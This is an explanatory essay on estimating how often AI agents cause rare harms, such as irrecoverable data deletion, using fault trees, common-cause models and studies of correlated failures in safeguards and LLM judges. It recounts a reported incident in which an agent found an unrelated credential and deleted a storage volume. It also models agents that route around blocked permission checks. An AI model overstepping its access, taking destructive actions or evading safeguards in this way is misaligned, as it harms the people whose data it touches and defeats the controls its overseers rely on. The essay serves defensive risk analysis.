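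Nuclear analysts now routinely model common causes. Many use a refinement of the beta factor that accounts for how often one, two, three or more components fail together, since a shared cause does not always disable the whole group. Lewis and colleagues considered it more important to prevent the shared causes, such as fires, floods and large electrical failures. An AI developer could likewise separate credentials before trying to estimate $\beta$ more precisely.

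### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Several groups have adapted these methods to AI, mostly for much larger harms than a deleted database. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) draw on a workshop of 22 experts and focus on catastrophic misuse, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, and some forms of loss of control. They think classical risk assessment suits AI poorly without significant changes, because it requires the analyst to specify most failure modes in advance.

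*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) offers a workbook that guides assessors through possible hazards and the paths from an AI system's characteristics to harm. The assessors use test results and other evidence, but they assign banded risk levels by judgement, not from a history of failures as engineers do for a valve's failure rate.

Other approaches give each step a probability. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how this can produce, for example, an annual probability of a specific failure. It also defines key risk indicators, measurements of a system's behaviour that serve as indirect evidence of risk. A tester can measure how often a model completes a simulated cyberattack, but translating that rate into the chance that a real attack succeeds takes judgement, as does estimating how many people will attempt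 one.

Some models used for cybersecurity multiply the probabilities of such steps as though the steps were independent or only weakly related. Jackson and colleagues contrast these with Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each event has a separate probability for every combination of its causes. A network can represent an attack whose later stages are possible only if the earlier ones succeed. But the number of probabilities doubles with each yes-or-no cause, so an event with three causes needs eight and one with ten needs 1,024. Where nobody has the data, the probabilities must come from experts, and Jackson and colleagues note that well-calibrated expert estimates are difficult to get.

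The deletion case is easier to estimate, because a tester can count destructive commands, failed checks and unusable backups. $\beta$ is the input most likely to rest on judgement, and it can easily affect the estimate more than the other inputs do. Raising $\beta$ from 1% to 30% multiplies the estimated rate by 15, while chance errors in the three counts could change it by a factor of about 2.5 in either direction.

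Lewis and colleagues accepted expert judgement for single steps, provided that the analyst labelled it clearly and the experts knew that kind of event well. They worried more about events nobody had experienced, such as the rupture of a nuclear pressure vessel. Many steps in catastrophic AI scenarios are closer to these unfamiliar events than to familiar ones such as a valve failure.

### Where agents strain the method

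A fault tree contains only the paths to failure that somebody thought of. Vesely and colleagues say that it covers the faults the analyst finds most credible, and Lewis and colleagues considered a complete tree impossible even in principle. With agents, the omissions can be large. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports on the hand-crafted part of Who&When, a collection of failed agent runs. In 45% of those failures, the model provider's content filter crashed the run, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. Existing classifications of agent failures had no category for this.

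Leaving out a path can only lower the estimate. If a tree accounted for 55% of a representative sample of failures, its total would be too low by a factor of about 1.8. A rare failure like the deletion has no such sample, and common failures may not reliably show which paths are missing. Estimates that follow a run through a fixed series of milestones can be too low for the same reason.

Fault trees also work best with clearly defined events. Vesely and colleagues use examples such as valves that are either fully open or fully closed, and they note that a partly open valve is harder to model. Much of what an agent does is similarly hard to classify. According to a report collected by the AI Incident Database (2026), an agent at PocketOS was working in a staging environment, a separate copy for testing, when it found a credential mismatch and decided to delete a storage volume to fix it. The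 Verge cautions that some details come from the chatbot's own account. A grader who saw only the command might well have classed it as routine cleanup.

A permission check may stop 99% of commands that openly erase a database but far fewer of those that look like cleaning up. If the tester measures the check on obvious commands and the agent issues ambiguous ones, the measured failure rate of 1 in 100 doesn't apply to the agent's commands. An action's consequences can also depend on later steps in the run. An agent that turns off backups at step 20 to save storage causes no irrecoverable loss until it deletes the data at step 80. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes silent failures of this type, in which the consequences of an early decision become visible only many steps later.

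Agents also repeat themselves. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) lists loops and failure to stop among agents' common failure modes, and *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* cites an analysis of 120 runs in which repeated actions were a recurring problem. If the permission check independently misses 1% of attempts, an agent that tries ten times gets past it with probability $1-0.99^{10}$, or 9.6%, which makes the deletion almost ten times as likely. If the check applies a fixed rule to an identical command, repetition makes no difference. An agent that rewords its command after each refusal is probably somewhere in between. The practical solution is to define the event as "at least one destructive command gets past the check during the run" and measure its rate per run.

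The hardest feature to represent is an agent's ability to choose another route when it is blocked, which mechanical parts such as valves do not have. The agent at PocketOS, according to the same report in the AI Incident Database, searched the code and found a token in a file unrelated to its task. Suppose that 5% of customers' systems contain such a token, and that an agent stopped by the permission check finds and uses it half the time. Destructive commands then get through in about 3.5% of cases instead of 1%. If the token also lets the agent erase the backups along with the data, the rate of irrecoverable deletion rises from one in 10 million runs to about one in 40,000, even though the three original rates are unchanged.

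An analyst who discovers this route can add it to the tree, and the developer can remove the tokens. But Vesely and colleagues point out that a system changed because of an analysis is a new system and needs its own analysis. For an agent, that means running it again without the tokens and recording what it tries next.

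## How dependence between events changes the answer

A fault tree can include every route to the deletion and still give a badly wrong rate if the analyst multiplies the separate rates of events that tend to occur together. In the earlier example, the component events A (permissions that reach live data), B (a delete command) and C (no usable backup) each occur in 1% of runs. If they were independent, all three would occur together in one run in a million. If they always occurred together, the rate would be 1%, which is 10,000 times higher, and if the three never all occurred in the same run, it would be zero.

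### The range that separate rates allow

Three events cannot occur together more often than the rarest of them occurs. If they are all rare, they need not occur together at all, because there are plenty of other runs for each to occur in. For $k$ events with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_k$, the limits, which statisticians call Fréchet bounds, are

$$\max\Big(0,\; \sum_i p_i-(k-1)\Big) \;\leq\; P(\text{all } k) \;\leq\; \min_i p_i .$$

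If three events each occur in 1% of runs, the sum of their probabilities minus 2 is negative, so the lower bound on how often all three occur together is zero. The upper bound is 1%. In a million runs, the rate is zero if the events are spread over 30,000 different runs with one event each, and 1% if the same 10,000 runs contain all three. The lower bound is more informative for common events. For example, three events that each occur in 90% of runs must all occur together in at least 70% of runs.

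Measuring two events in the same runs narrows the range because it shows how often they occur together, which separate tests cannot show. If a tester finds that A and B occur together in 0.05% of runs, then A, B and C cannot all occur in more than 0.05% of runs, whatever the rate of C.

### A condition that raises every rate

Suppose that 1% of runs take place in neglected accounts, where permissions are too broad, instructions are out of date and nobody has maintained the backups. In these runs, each of the three events has a probability of 0.5. In all other runs, each has a probability of 0.505%. Within each group the events are independent. The overall rate of each event is then

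$$0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.00505 = 0.01,$$

so someone who measures the events separately still finds 1% for each. But the probability of all three is

$$0.01 \times 0.5^3 + 0.99 \times 0.00505^3 = 0.00125,$$

or 0.125%, which is 1,250 times the independent figure.

| Component events in the run | Runs per million if independent | Runs per million with neglected accounts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 970,299 | 976,326 |
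| One | 29,403 | 18,599 |
| Two | 297 | 3,825 |
| All three | 1 | 1,250 |

Both columns contain 30,000 events. The neglected accounts concentrate them in fewer runs, so the share of runs with no event also rises, from 97.0% to 97.6%.

The chain rule gives the same answer and shows where the factor of 1,250 comes from. Half of the runs that contain A are in neglected accounts, so the probability of B given A is about 25.3% instead of 1%. If A and B both happen, the account is almost certainly neglected, so the probability of C is about 49.5%. Multiplying 1%, 25.3% and 49.5% gives 0.125%. A shared condition can therefore dominate the result even when it makes each event only 50% likely, whereas the shared cause in the beta-factor model made every component fail for certain.

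The correlation between any two of these events is only 0.24, and even much smaller correlations can matter. If a condition arises in one run in 100,000 and makes all three events certain, the correlation is about 0.001, but all three occur in 11 runs per million, eleven times the rate if they were independent. A test of 10,000 runs would easily reveal the neglected accounts, because A and B would occur together in about 25 runs instead of one, but it would not reveal the rarer condition, which raises the expected number of such runs only from 1 to 1.1.

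The same is true of longer sequences. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps per task and makes an error on 1% of steps overall. If errors are independent, 37% of runs are free of errors. If half of the tasks carry no risk and the other half carry a 2% risk at every step, the overall rate is still 1%, but 57% of runs are free of errors. Positive dependence of this kind makes runs with no errors more likely, and also runs with an error at every step. Assuming independence therefore overestimates the rate of failures that any single error can cause, and underestimates the rate of failures that require every component event to occur.

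### Covariance and a claim about correlated errors

With two events, the effect is exact. The covariance, $c$, is the amount by which the probability of both exceeds the product of their rates:

$$P(\text{both}) = p_1p_2 + c .$$

The probability that neither occurs is $1-p_1-p_2+P(\text{both})$, which rearranges to

$$P(\text{neither}) = (1-p_1)(1-p_2) + c .$$

Compared with independence, a positive covariance $c$ raises the chance of two failures and the chance of none by $c$ each, and lowers the chance of exactly one by $2c$.

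Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in an appendix to *Beyond pass@1*, make the opposite claim, that correlated errors lower an agent's chance of completing every step. They consider a task with $T$ steps that each fail with probability $\epsilon$, and write the covariance between any two steps as $\rho\epsilon^2$. They show correctly that positive covariance increases the variance of the number of failed steps. From this they conclude that

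$$P(\text{no step fails}) \leq \exp\!\left(-\epsilon T-\frac{\rho\epsilon^2\,T(T-1)}{2}\right).$$

A two-step task is enough to test this. If each step fails 10% of the time and the covariance between the failures is 0.05, then by the identity above, both steps fail with probability 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06, and neither fails with probability 0.81 + 0.05 = 0.86. The claimed upper bound is $\exp(-0.2-0.05)$, or about 0.78. The true probability of 0.86 is higher than both this bound and the 0.81 that independence would give.

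The mistake is inferring fewer successes from a larger variance. The correlation leaves the average number of failed steps at 0.2 but widens the spread, so more runs have two failures and more have none. At this error rate, the bound is wrong for any covariance above about 0.005.

The error affects the paper's advice. Khanal and colleagues recommend that developers who want reliable agents prioritise reducing the correlation between errors over reducing the error rate alone. In the two-step example, removing the correlation without changing the error rate would lower the chance of success from 86% to 81%. One mistake may well confuse an agent and lead to more, as they suggest. But that doesn't change the probability of a run with no mistakes, which depends only on how often the agent errs when every earlier step has gone right. If success falls unexpectedly fast on long tasks, the later steps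 may simply be harder.

### Program versions that fail together

If a destructive command has to get past two safeguards, positive covariance between their failures makes harm more likely than if they failed independently. Software engineers encountered this with N-version programming, which runs separately written versions of a program and takes the majority answer.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with one another. Each version first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets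 differed so that testing would not remove the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

Six of the versions never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, while Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that there would have been about 127 such inputs if failures were independent. Three or more versions failed together on 704 of the million inputs, including two on which eight versions failed. With independent failures, the expected number would have been less than one. A version from Irvine failed on all 323 inputs on which one version from Virginia failed.

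Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. The same mistake could cause different failures in different programs, because it interacted with the rest of the code. The straight-line mistake caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, though the first version failed whenever the second did.

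Most of the programmers had little professional experience, but Knight and Leveson point out that the version by their most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other versions. They limit their conclusion to this one application, and say that N-version programming may still improve reliability, though by less than it would if the versions failed independently.

### Why hard inputs defeat several versions

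Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programs written separately could fail together. Their model gives each input $x$ a difficulty $\theta(x)$, the proportion of all the programs that programmers might write for the task that would fail on that input. Two programs chosen at random then both fail on $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over the inputs that occur in use gives

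$$P(\text{both fail}) = \text{mean}(\theta^2) = \text{mean}(\theta)^2 + \text{variance}(\theta).$$

The first term is the product of the two average failure rates. The second is the covariance, which is zero only if every input that occurs is equally difficult. The programs can fail together even if the programmers do not communicate or copy each other.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall. Both land tails with probability $0.5 \times 0.4^2 + 0.5 \times 0.6^2 = 0.26$, compared with 0.25 if they were independent. The neglected accounts are a more extreme example of the same effect.

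When failures are rare, the variance in difficulty across inputs can add far more to the joint failure rate than the product of the individual rates does. Since nobody had measured difficulty, Eckhardt and Lee assumed a distribution in which about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail and even the hardest inputs cause only 10% of programs to fail. The average program fails on two inputs in 10,000. Two programs fail together on about six inputs in a million, roughly 145 times the rate expected if failures were independent. A majority vote would need 17 programs to bring its failure probability below one in a billion, but only five if failures were independent.

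Some inputs may be so hard that most versions of a program fail on them. On those inputs, adding more versions makes the majority more likely to be wrong. In another of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the system's failure probability never falls below 5 in a million, however many versions it uses.

These formulas describe programs drawn at random from one population. Two particular programs can fail on entirely different inputs, and safeguards that work in different ways can differ in which inputs they are likely to fail on. The probability that both safeguards fail is then the product of their average failure rates plus the covariance between their failure probabilities across inputs. This covariance is negative if one safeguard tends to be reliable on the inputs where the other often fails. Developers can therefore look for a second safeguard that works well where the first is weak.

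*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which testing makes individual versions of a program more reliable but may make them less diverse. For instance, if developers debug two safeguards against the same test cases, both may end up with weaknesses only in situations those cases don't cover.

### Shared errors among language models

Safeguards built on language models from different companies may still make correlated mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies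 and had different architectures.

How often models give the same wrong answer matters for a majority vote, because matching wrong answers can outvote a correct one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that failing models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was 84.3% accurate, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. But for two safeguards that only approve or block a command, the important number is how often both are wrong at once.

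*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports how often nine models from seven families were right or wrong together. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their answers on 1,000 items with the majority view of 100 human annotators, and each model was wrong on about 28% to 36% of items. If their errors were independent, all nine would be right on about 29 items and all nine wrong on about 0.04. In fact, all nine were right on 290 and all nine wrong on 51. As with the neglected accounts, both extremes were more common than they would be under independence, total success by a factor of about 10 and total failure by a factor of more than 1,000.

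Kohli converts the average correlation into an effective number of independent judges, using the formula applied earlier to repeated runs of one task. The nine judges provide about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly found that ten judges were equivalent to 3.5, and that differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. These effective numbers measure how much information a vote contains, but they cannot be used as exponents to calculate the probability that every judge fails. Raising Kohli's average error rate of 32% to the power of 2.2 gives more than 8%, while all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of items.

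An evaluator who could identify the hard inputs in advance could correct the calculation by multiplying the error rates within each level of difficulty and then averaging over the levels. Kohli tried this by dividing the items into three groups by how much the human annotators disagreed. The grouping explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have achieved, so human disagreement was evidently a poor guide to which items the models would get wrong together.

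Language models also write programs that share faults. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used twelve models to generate solutions to 224 programming problems. A majority vote among five solutions raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, about 44% of the improvement that independence would have allowed. When all five came from the same model, the vote achieved only 24% of the possible improvement. Changing the prompt made almost no difference.

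Nogueira and colleagues' score for shared failures rose from 2.04 on ordinary inputs to 3.39 on edge cases, such as the largest input a program must accept. Some of this increase is presumably because there were about twice as many edge cases, and the score grows with the number of tests even if the correlation stays the same. The rest suggests that solutions are especially likely to fail together in unusual situations, which is worrying for anyone who relies on redundancy to prevent rare harms.

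*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents, using the original specification and models as recent as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Of 69 attempts in three programming languages, 48 passed the 200 initial tests, and 27 of those never failed on a million further inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the faulty versions made the same geometrical mistake. To find the smallest circle around three points, they used the circle through all three, which is sometimes larger than necessary.

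Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs, from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three. Ron and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that the method is useful. But the individual failure rates imply that groups of three would fail on only about 0.3 inputs in a million if the versions were independent. Voting therefore reduced failures by a factor of about three, compared with more than a thousand under independence.

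### Testing safeguards together

To find out how often two safeguards fail together, a tester has to give both the same commands. The chain rule requires the second safeguard's failure rate on the commands that the first one misses, which also determines how much protection the second one adds.

Suppose that a permission check and a human reviewer each miss 1% of destructive commands when tested separately. If their misses were independent, one command in 10,000 would get past both. A tester then sends 10,000 destructive commands through the check, which misses 100, and gives those 100 to the reviewer. If the reviewer approves 30, then 30 in 10,000 got past both. The reviewer's estimated miss rate on these commands is 30%, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so it is clearly above the 1% expected under independence. This test requires the reviewer to look at only 100 commands,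 whereas measuring a 1% miss rate separately to the same relative precision would take several thousand.

Joint testing can also change which safeguard a developer chooses. Suppose that one candidate misses 1% of commands overall but half of those that the permission check misses. Another misses 5% of commands overall and 5% of those that the check misses. The second candidate is worse on its own, but combined with a check that misses 1% of commands, it would let through 5 in 10,000, compared with 50 for the first. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) makes the same argument about AI safety research. Ten techniques whose failures are perfectly correlated provide no more protection than one, so a technique that fails more often can be more valuable if it fails at different times from the others.

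The final test should use the assembled system, because one safeguard can change what the next one receives. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) compared failure rates calculated from separate tests of a language model's safeguards with the rate measured for the whole system. The calculated rate was lower in every comparison precise enough to show a difference.

A joint test can expose strong dependence with a modest number of commands, but supporting a claim of independence takes many more. If the reviewer stops all 100 commands that the check missed, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3% on the reviewer's failure rate for such commands. The bound on both failing is then 3 in 10,000, which is three times the rate that independence predicts and no lower than the bound from counting joint failures directly. To lower the bound to the predicted rate, the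 tester would need about 300 commands that the check misses, and therefore about 30,000 commands in total. For much lower rates, the number of tests becomes impractical, and Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that subjective arguments for independence are not strong enough to replace the tests.

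## What agent runs show about dependence between steps

Testing two safeguards together takes a special experiment, but an agent's steps occur together in every run. A developer who keeps logs can therefore see which steps went wrong in the same run, and check whether multiplying the steps' separate failure rates gives the correct rate for the whole run.

### Testing for independence in agent logs

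One test for dependence compares the share of full runs that succeed with the share expected if the steps were independent. To calculate the expected share, the tester measures how often the agent completes each step when given that step alone, then multiplies the rates. If an agent completes each of ten steps 95% of the time, about 60% of runs should succeed if the steps are independent. If 750 of 1,000 runs succeed, the difference is about ten standard errors, far too large to be chance. But it is evidence of dependence only if a run needs all ten steps to succeed and each step is as hard within a run as it is alone.

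Another test, which needs only the full runs, compares the agent's error rate just after an error with its rate just after a correct step. According to figures collected in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the coding agent SWE-agent, running GPT-4, eventually succeeded with 90.5% of its edits, but with only 57.2% once an attempt had failed. The drop may reflect carry-over, in which one error makes the next more likely, but it could also arise because some edits are harder than others. An agent will fail repeatedly on hard edits even if its first failure has no effect on the second.

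Differences in task difficulty alone can make the error rate much higher after an error than after a correct step. Suppose an agent errs on 2% of steps in half of its tasks and on 20% in the other half, and that errors have no effect on later steps. It will still err on 18% of the steps that follow an error and 10% of those that follow a correct step, because an error usually means the task is hard.

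To remove this effect, the tester can run the same agent on the same task many times and compare only those runs with each other. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two programming tasks. One agent solved the first task in nine of ten runs and the second in one of ten. A predictor that uses only these rates gives a random failed run a higher score than a random successful one 90% of the time (counting ties as half). When both runs come from the same task, that figure falls to 50%, which is no better than chance. Across much larger collections of runs, such a predictor scored up to 94.5% overall and exactly 50% within tasks. Predictors based on the early part of each run scored only 50% to 55% within tasks, although they improved later in the run. Either early errors have little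 effect on the outcome in these collections, or the predictors fail to detect the errors that do.

Most tasks contribute nothing to this kind of comparison. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran a coding agent eight times on each of 150 tasks, and 68% of the runs succeeded. If every task had been equally hard, about seven would have succeeded in all eight runs and probably none would have failed in all eight. The actual numbers were 77 and 28. Only 21 tasks had between two and six successes.

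The tester also has to decide what counts as an error. Shen and colleagues asked four AI judges to mark the first mistake in failed runs, then restarted the agent repeatedly from just before and just after each marked step. For 66% of the marks, the agent's chance of success did not fall at that step. An error rate "after the first mistake" could therefore be the rate after a harmless step. Restarting avoids this problem because it measures a conditional probability directly, but it took Shen and colleagues an average of 331 continuations for each failed run.

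### Chains that succeed more often than the product predicts

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) compares the product of separate success rates with whole-run success for 19 models. The benchmark, from the software company Postman, tests whether agents can complete jobs by calling web services. In one task, a nightly data transfer fails because an access token has expired, and the agent must renew the token and report the current reading. The tasks belong to 13 simulated worlds, each with a storyline of up to 20 segments. An agent may get a segment alone or at the end of a chain that starts at the beginning of the storyline. Each model attempted all 467 tasks five times.

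OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single segments and 72.7% of the 20-segment chains. If segments failed independently, it would have passed about 35% of the chains ($0.949^{20}$).

| Segments in the chain | GPT-5.5's pass rate if independent | Observed pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 92.3% |
| 10 | 59% | 75.0% |
| 15 | 46% | 72.7% |
| 20 | 35% | 72.7% |

The 20-segment chains come from only eleven worlds, so the observed rate is uncertain, but its entire 90% interval (45.5% to 90.9%) is above the prediction.

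Across all 19 models, the pass rate would be 41.4% if steps were independent, but the observed rate was 74.4%. These figures exclude two worlds in which no model passed the full chain. Wan and colleagues multiplied the rates separately for each model and world before averaging, so differences between models or between worlds do not explain the gap. Khanal and colleagues claimed that positively correlated errors produce a gap in the opposite direction.

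However, some of the gap comes from the grading. The product is the probability of passing all 20 segments, whereas a chain run passes if its final answer, its final state and any earlier results that the chain's grading depends on are correct. Wan and colleagues deliberately included few such dependencies, and the agent's instructions describe a single goal centred on the last segment, so the agent can skip much of the storyline. Successful runs of 20-segment chains made a median of 14 calls, fewer than one per segment.

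At 94.9% per segment, a chain of about six independent segments would have a pass rate of 72.7%. If the grading in effect required only six of the 20 segments, GPT-5.5's result would therefore be no evidence of dependence.

Wan and colleagues offer a second explanation, that a model that copes with the early part of a world also tends to cope with the rest. They do not measure how much each explanation contributes. A fairer test would multiply only the rates of the segments that each chain's grader checks. This should be possible because they have published the tasks and more than 44,000 transcripts.

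The failures were also concentrated in two of the nine worlds behind the 74.4% figure. In 169 of the 219 failed runs, the agent put the simulated services into the correct state but then submitted an answer that the grader rejected, and 167 of those runs came from these two worlds. The models passed only 4.2% of the full chains in one of them and 17.9% in the other. In the remaining seven worlds they passed 92.5%, almost the same as their 92.9% on single segments. A constant risk per segment would not make a 20-segment chain about as easy as one segment in most worlds and much harder in two.

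### Errors that lead to more errors

An experimenter can test whether errors cause further errors by inserting them deliberately. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a list of words with a number for each. Each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, yet even the best model tested had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake.

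Sinha and colleagues then replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial histories that contained a chosen proportion of errors. They scored each turn by whether the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. Models were less accurate at turn 100 when the history contained more errors, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Because they set the error rate, differences in task difficulty cannot explain the result.

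A long history reduced accuracy even when it contained no errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters had largely overcome that problem, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The effect may be weaker in leading agents, since they now generally reason before they act. Adding numbers is much simpler than an agent's usual work, but Sinha and colleagues also report self-conditioning on more realistic agent benchmarks.

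Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, looked for carry-over between steps in ordinary tool use, with data from 22 models that attempted 108 tasks three times each. Lee called a tool "canonical" for a task if more than half of the successful runs used it, and kept only the model-task pairs with both successes and failures. A call to a non-canonical tool raised the chance that the next call would also be non-canonical by 22.7 percentage points, from a baseline of 18.1%. The estimate compares calls within the same run, so it isn't explained by some runs or tasks having more non-canonical calls overall. But non-canonical calls aren't necessarily errors. An agent that takes a different but valid route may need several in a row, and this analysis can't distinguish that from one error leading to another.

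The increase was 24.7 points in failed runs and 20.7 in successful ones, so detours persisted even when the agent eventually completed the task. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) also found correlated errors in the runs of four models, with step limits of up to 50.

The effect of such errors on the whole run depends on whether the agent recovers. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, an AI model annotated 95 failed runs. In 68 of them, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. Agents responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the effects of the error, and four removed part of them. A recovery rate cannot be estimated from this sample because an agent that recovers fully usually succeeds, and the sample includes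 only failed runs.

The paper also has a simple model of recovery. At each step a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. A clean run becomes contaminated with probability $q$. A contaminated run recovers with probability $r$, fails with probability $b$, and otherwise stays contaminated. If $C_n$ and $D_n$ are the probabilities that a run is clean or contaminated after $n$ steps, then

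$$C_{n+1} = (1-q)\,C_n + r\,D_n, \qquad D_{n+1} = q\,C_n + (1-r-b)\,D_n .$$

A run that starts clean has $C_0 = 1$ and $D_0 = 0$, and its chance of avoiding failure for $n$ steps is $C_n + D_n$. With $q = 3\%$ and $b = 5\%$, a run without recovery has an 11% chance of avoiding failure for 100 steps. If $r$ is 25%, the chance rises to 64%, because a contaminated run then has only a one-in-six chance, $b/(r+b)$, of failing before it recovers. These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a real agent.

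### Why both findings can be true

With $r = 25\%$, a contaminated run has a 70% chance of still being contaminated at the next step, while a clean run has only a 3% chance of becoming contaminated. Errors therefore lead to more errors, yet most runs of 100 steps avoid failure. A success rate above the product of the step success rates is unsurprising if agents can repair many of their errors or if those errors do not affect the final result.

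Repair is not even necessary. Suppose that a run must be free of errors, and that an agent errs on 5.1% of all steps, but on 40% of steps after an error and 3.2% after a correct step. The chance of 20 correct steps in a row is

$$0.949 \times 0.968^{19} \approx 51\%,$$

compared with 35% if the errors were independent. As with the neglected accounts, the errors are concentrated in fewer runs.

This calculation uses an error rate averaged over every step in the log. APIFlow-Bench instead tests steps in isolation, so the agent has no earlier errors to repeat and self-conditioning does not affect the rates. Multiplying the success rates for isolated steps gives the correct chance of an error-free run if a history of correct steps does not change the agent's accuracy. The product will be too high if a long history reduces accuracy, as Sinha and colleagues found it can, and too low if the agent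 learns from its early steps how a service works.

A tester therefore needs to record where each step rate came from, and whether a run must be free of errors to count as a success or only has to end well. Otherwise, the same dependence could seem to help the agent in one log and harm it in another.

### From a 50% horizon to 99% reliability

Testers often have success rates for whole tasks of different lengths but none for individual steps. The research organisation METR measures length by how long a task takes a human, and reports the length at which an agent succeeds half the time, its 50% horizon. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord fitted METR's results with a constant hazard, meaning that an agent which has not yet failed always has the same chance of failing in the next minute of human working time. If $h$ is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on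 a task of length $t$ is

$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-t/h}.$$

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton that uses the Weibull distribution, a standard model for hazards that change over time. Written in terms of the 50% horizon, it adds one parameter, $k$:

$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-(t/h)^k}.$$

The hazard is constant if $k = 1$ and declines during the task if $k$ is smaller. Hamilton estimated a $k$ below 1 for every model, with values around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. Solving for $t$ gives the longest task on which the agent succeeds with probability $p$:

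$$t_p = h\,\big(\log_2(1/p)\big)^{1/k}.$$

For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, the two models imply the following:

| Required success rate | Longest task, constant hazard | Longest task, declining hazard ($k = 0.6$) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 99% | 8.7 minutes | 31 seconds |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds | 0.7 seconds |

A declining hazard improves the forecast for tasks longer than the 50% horizon. This agent would complete a 20-hour task 35% of the time, compared with 25% under a constant hazard. But an agent with a declining hazard is less reliable on short tasks than a constant-hazard agent with the same 50% horizon, because more of its risk comes at the start. At 99% reliability, the constant-hazard agent's horizon is about 17 times as long.

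According to Ord, METR's own curve, the log-logistic, fits the results slightly better than the Weibull. Its 99% horizon would be about ten minutes here, 20 times as long as the Weibull's. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because it seems more plausible before looking at the data, but concludes that the data cannot show which curve is right and that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain. The last row of the table shows the risk of extrapolating further. METR's tasks cannot establish how often an agent fails at something that takes a human less than a second, and even a failure rate of one in a thousand is very high compared with one deletion in a million runs.

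Using these curves to describe steps is also a problem because METR compared different tasks of different lengths and did not track when each run failed. A two-hour task may require different skills from two one-hour tasks done in sequence. Ord noted in the original article that the mix of easy and hard tasks could also account for the apparent decline. A value of 0.6 for $k$ therefore does not show that step 80 of a run is safer than step 20. To show that, a tester would have to record when failures occur in repeated runs of the same task, or restart runs from intermediate states as Shen and colleagues did.

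### Ordinary errors and harmful actions

These studies examine agents failing at their assigned tasks. An agent that deletes a customer's data, however, may carry out every other step correctly. The agent at PocketOS found a credential, used it successfully and issued a command that worked. To estimate the rate of this kind of harm, we need to know whether success at one step makes success at later steps more likely. Wan and colleagues suggest that an agent that manages the first steps of a difficult job is also likely to manage the rest. The same may be true once an agent has started on a harmful job, in which case multiplying the success rates of the separate steps would underestimate the rate of harm. An agent that makes more ordinary mistakes might cause fewer deletions of this kind, because it would more often fail to complete them.

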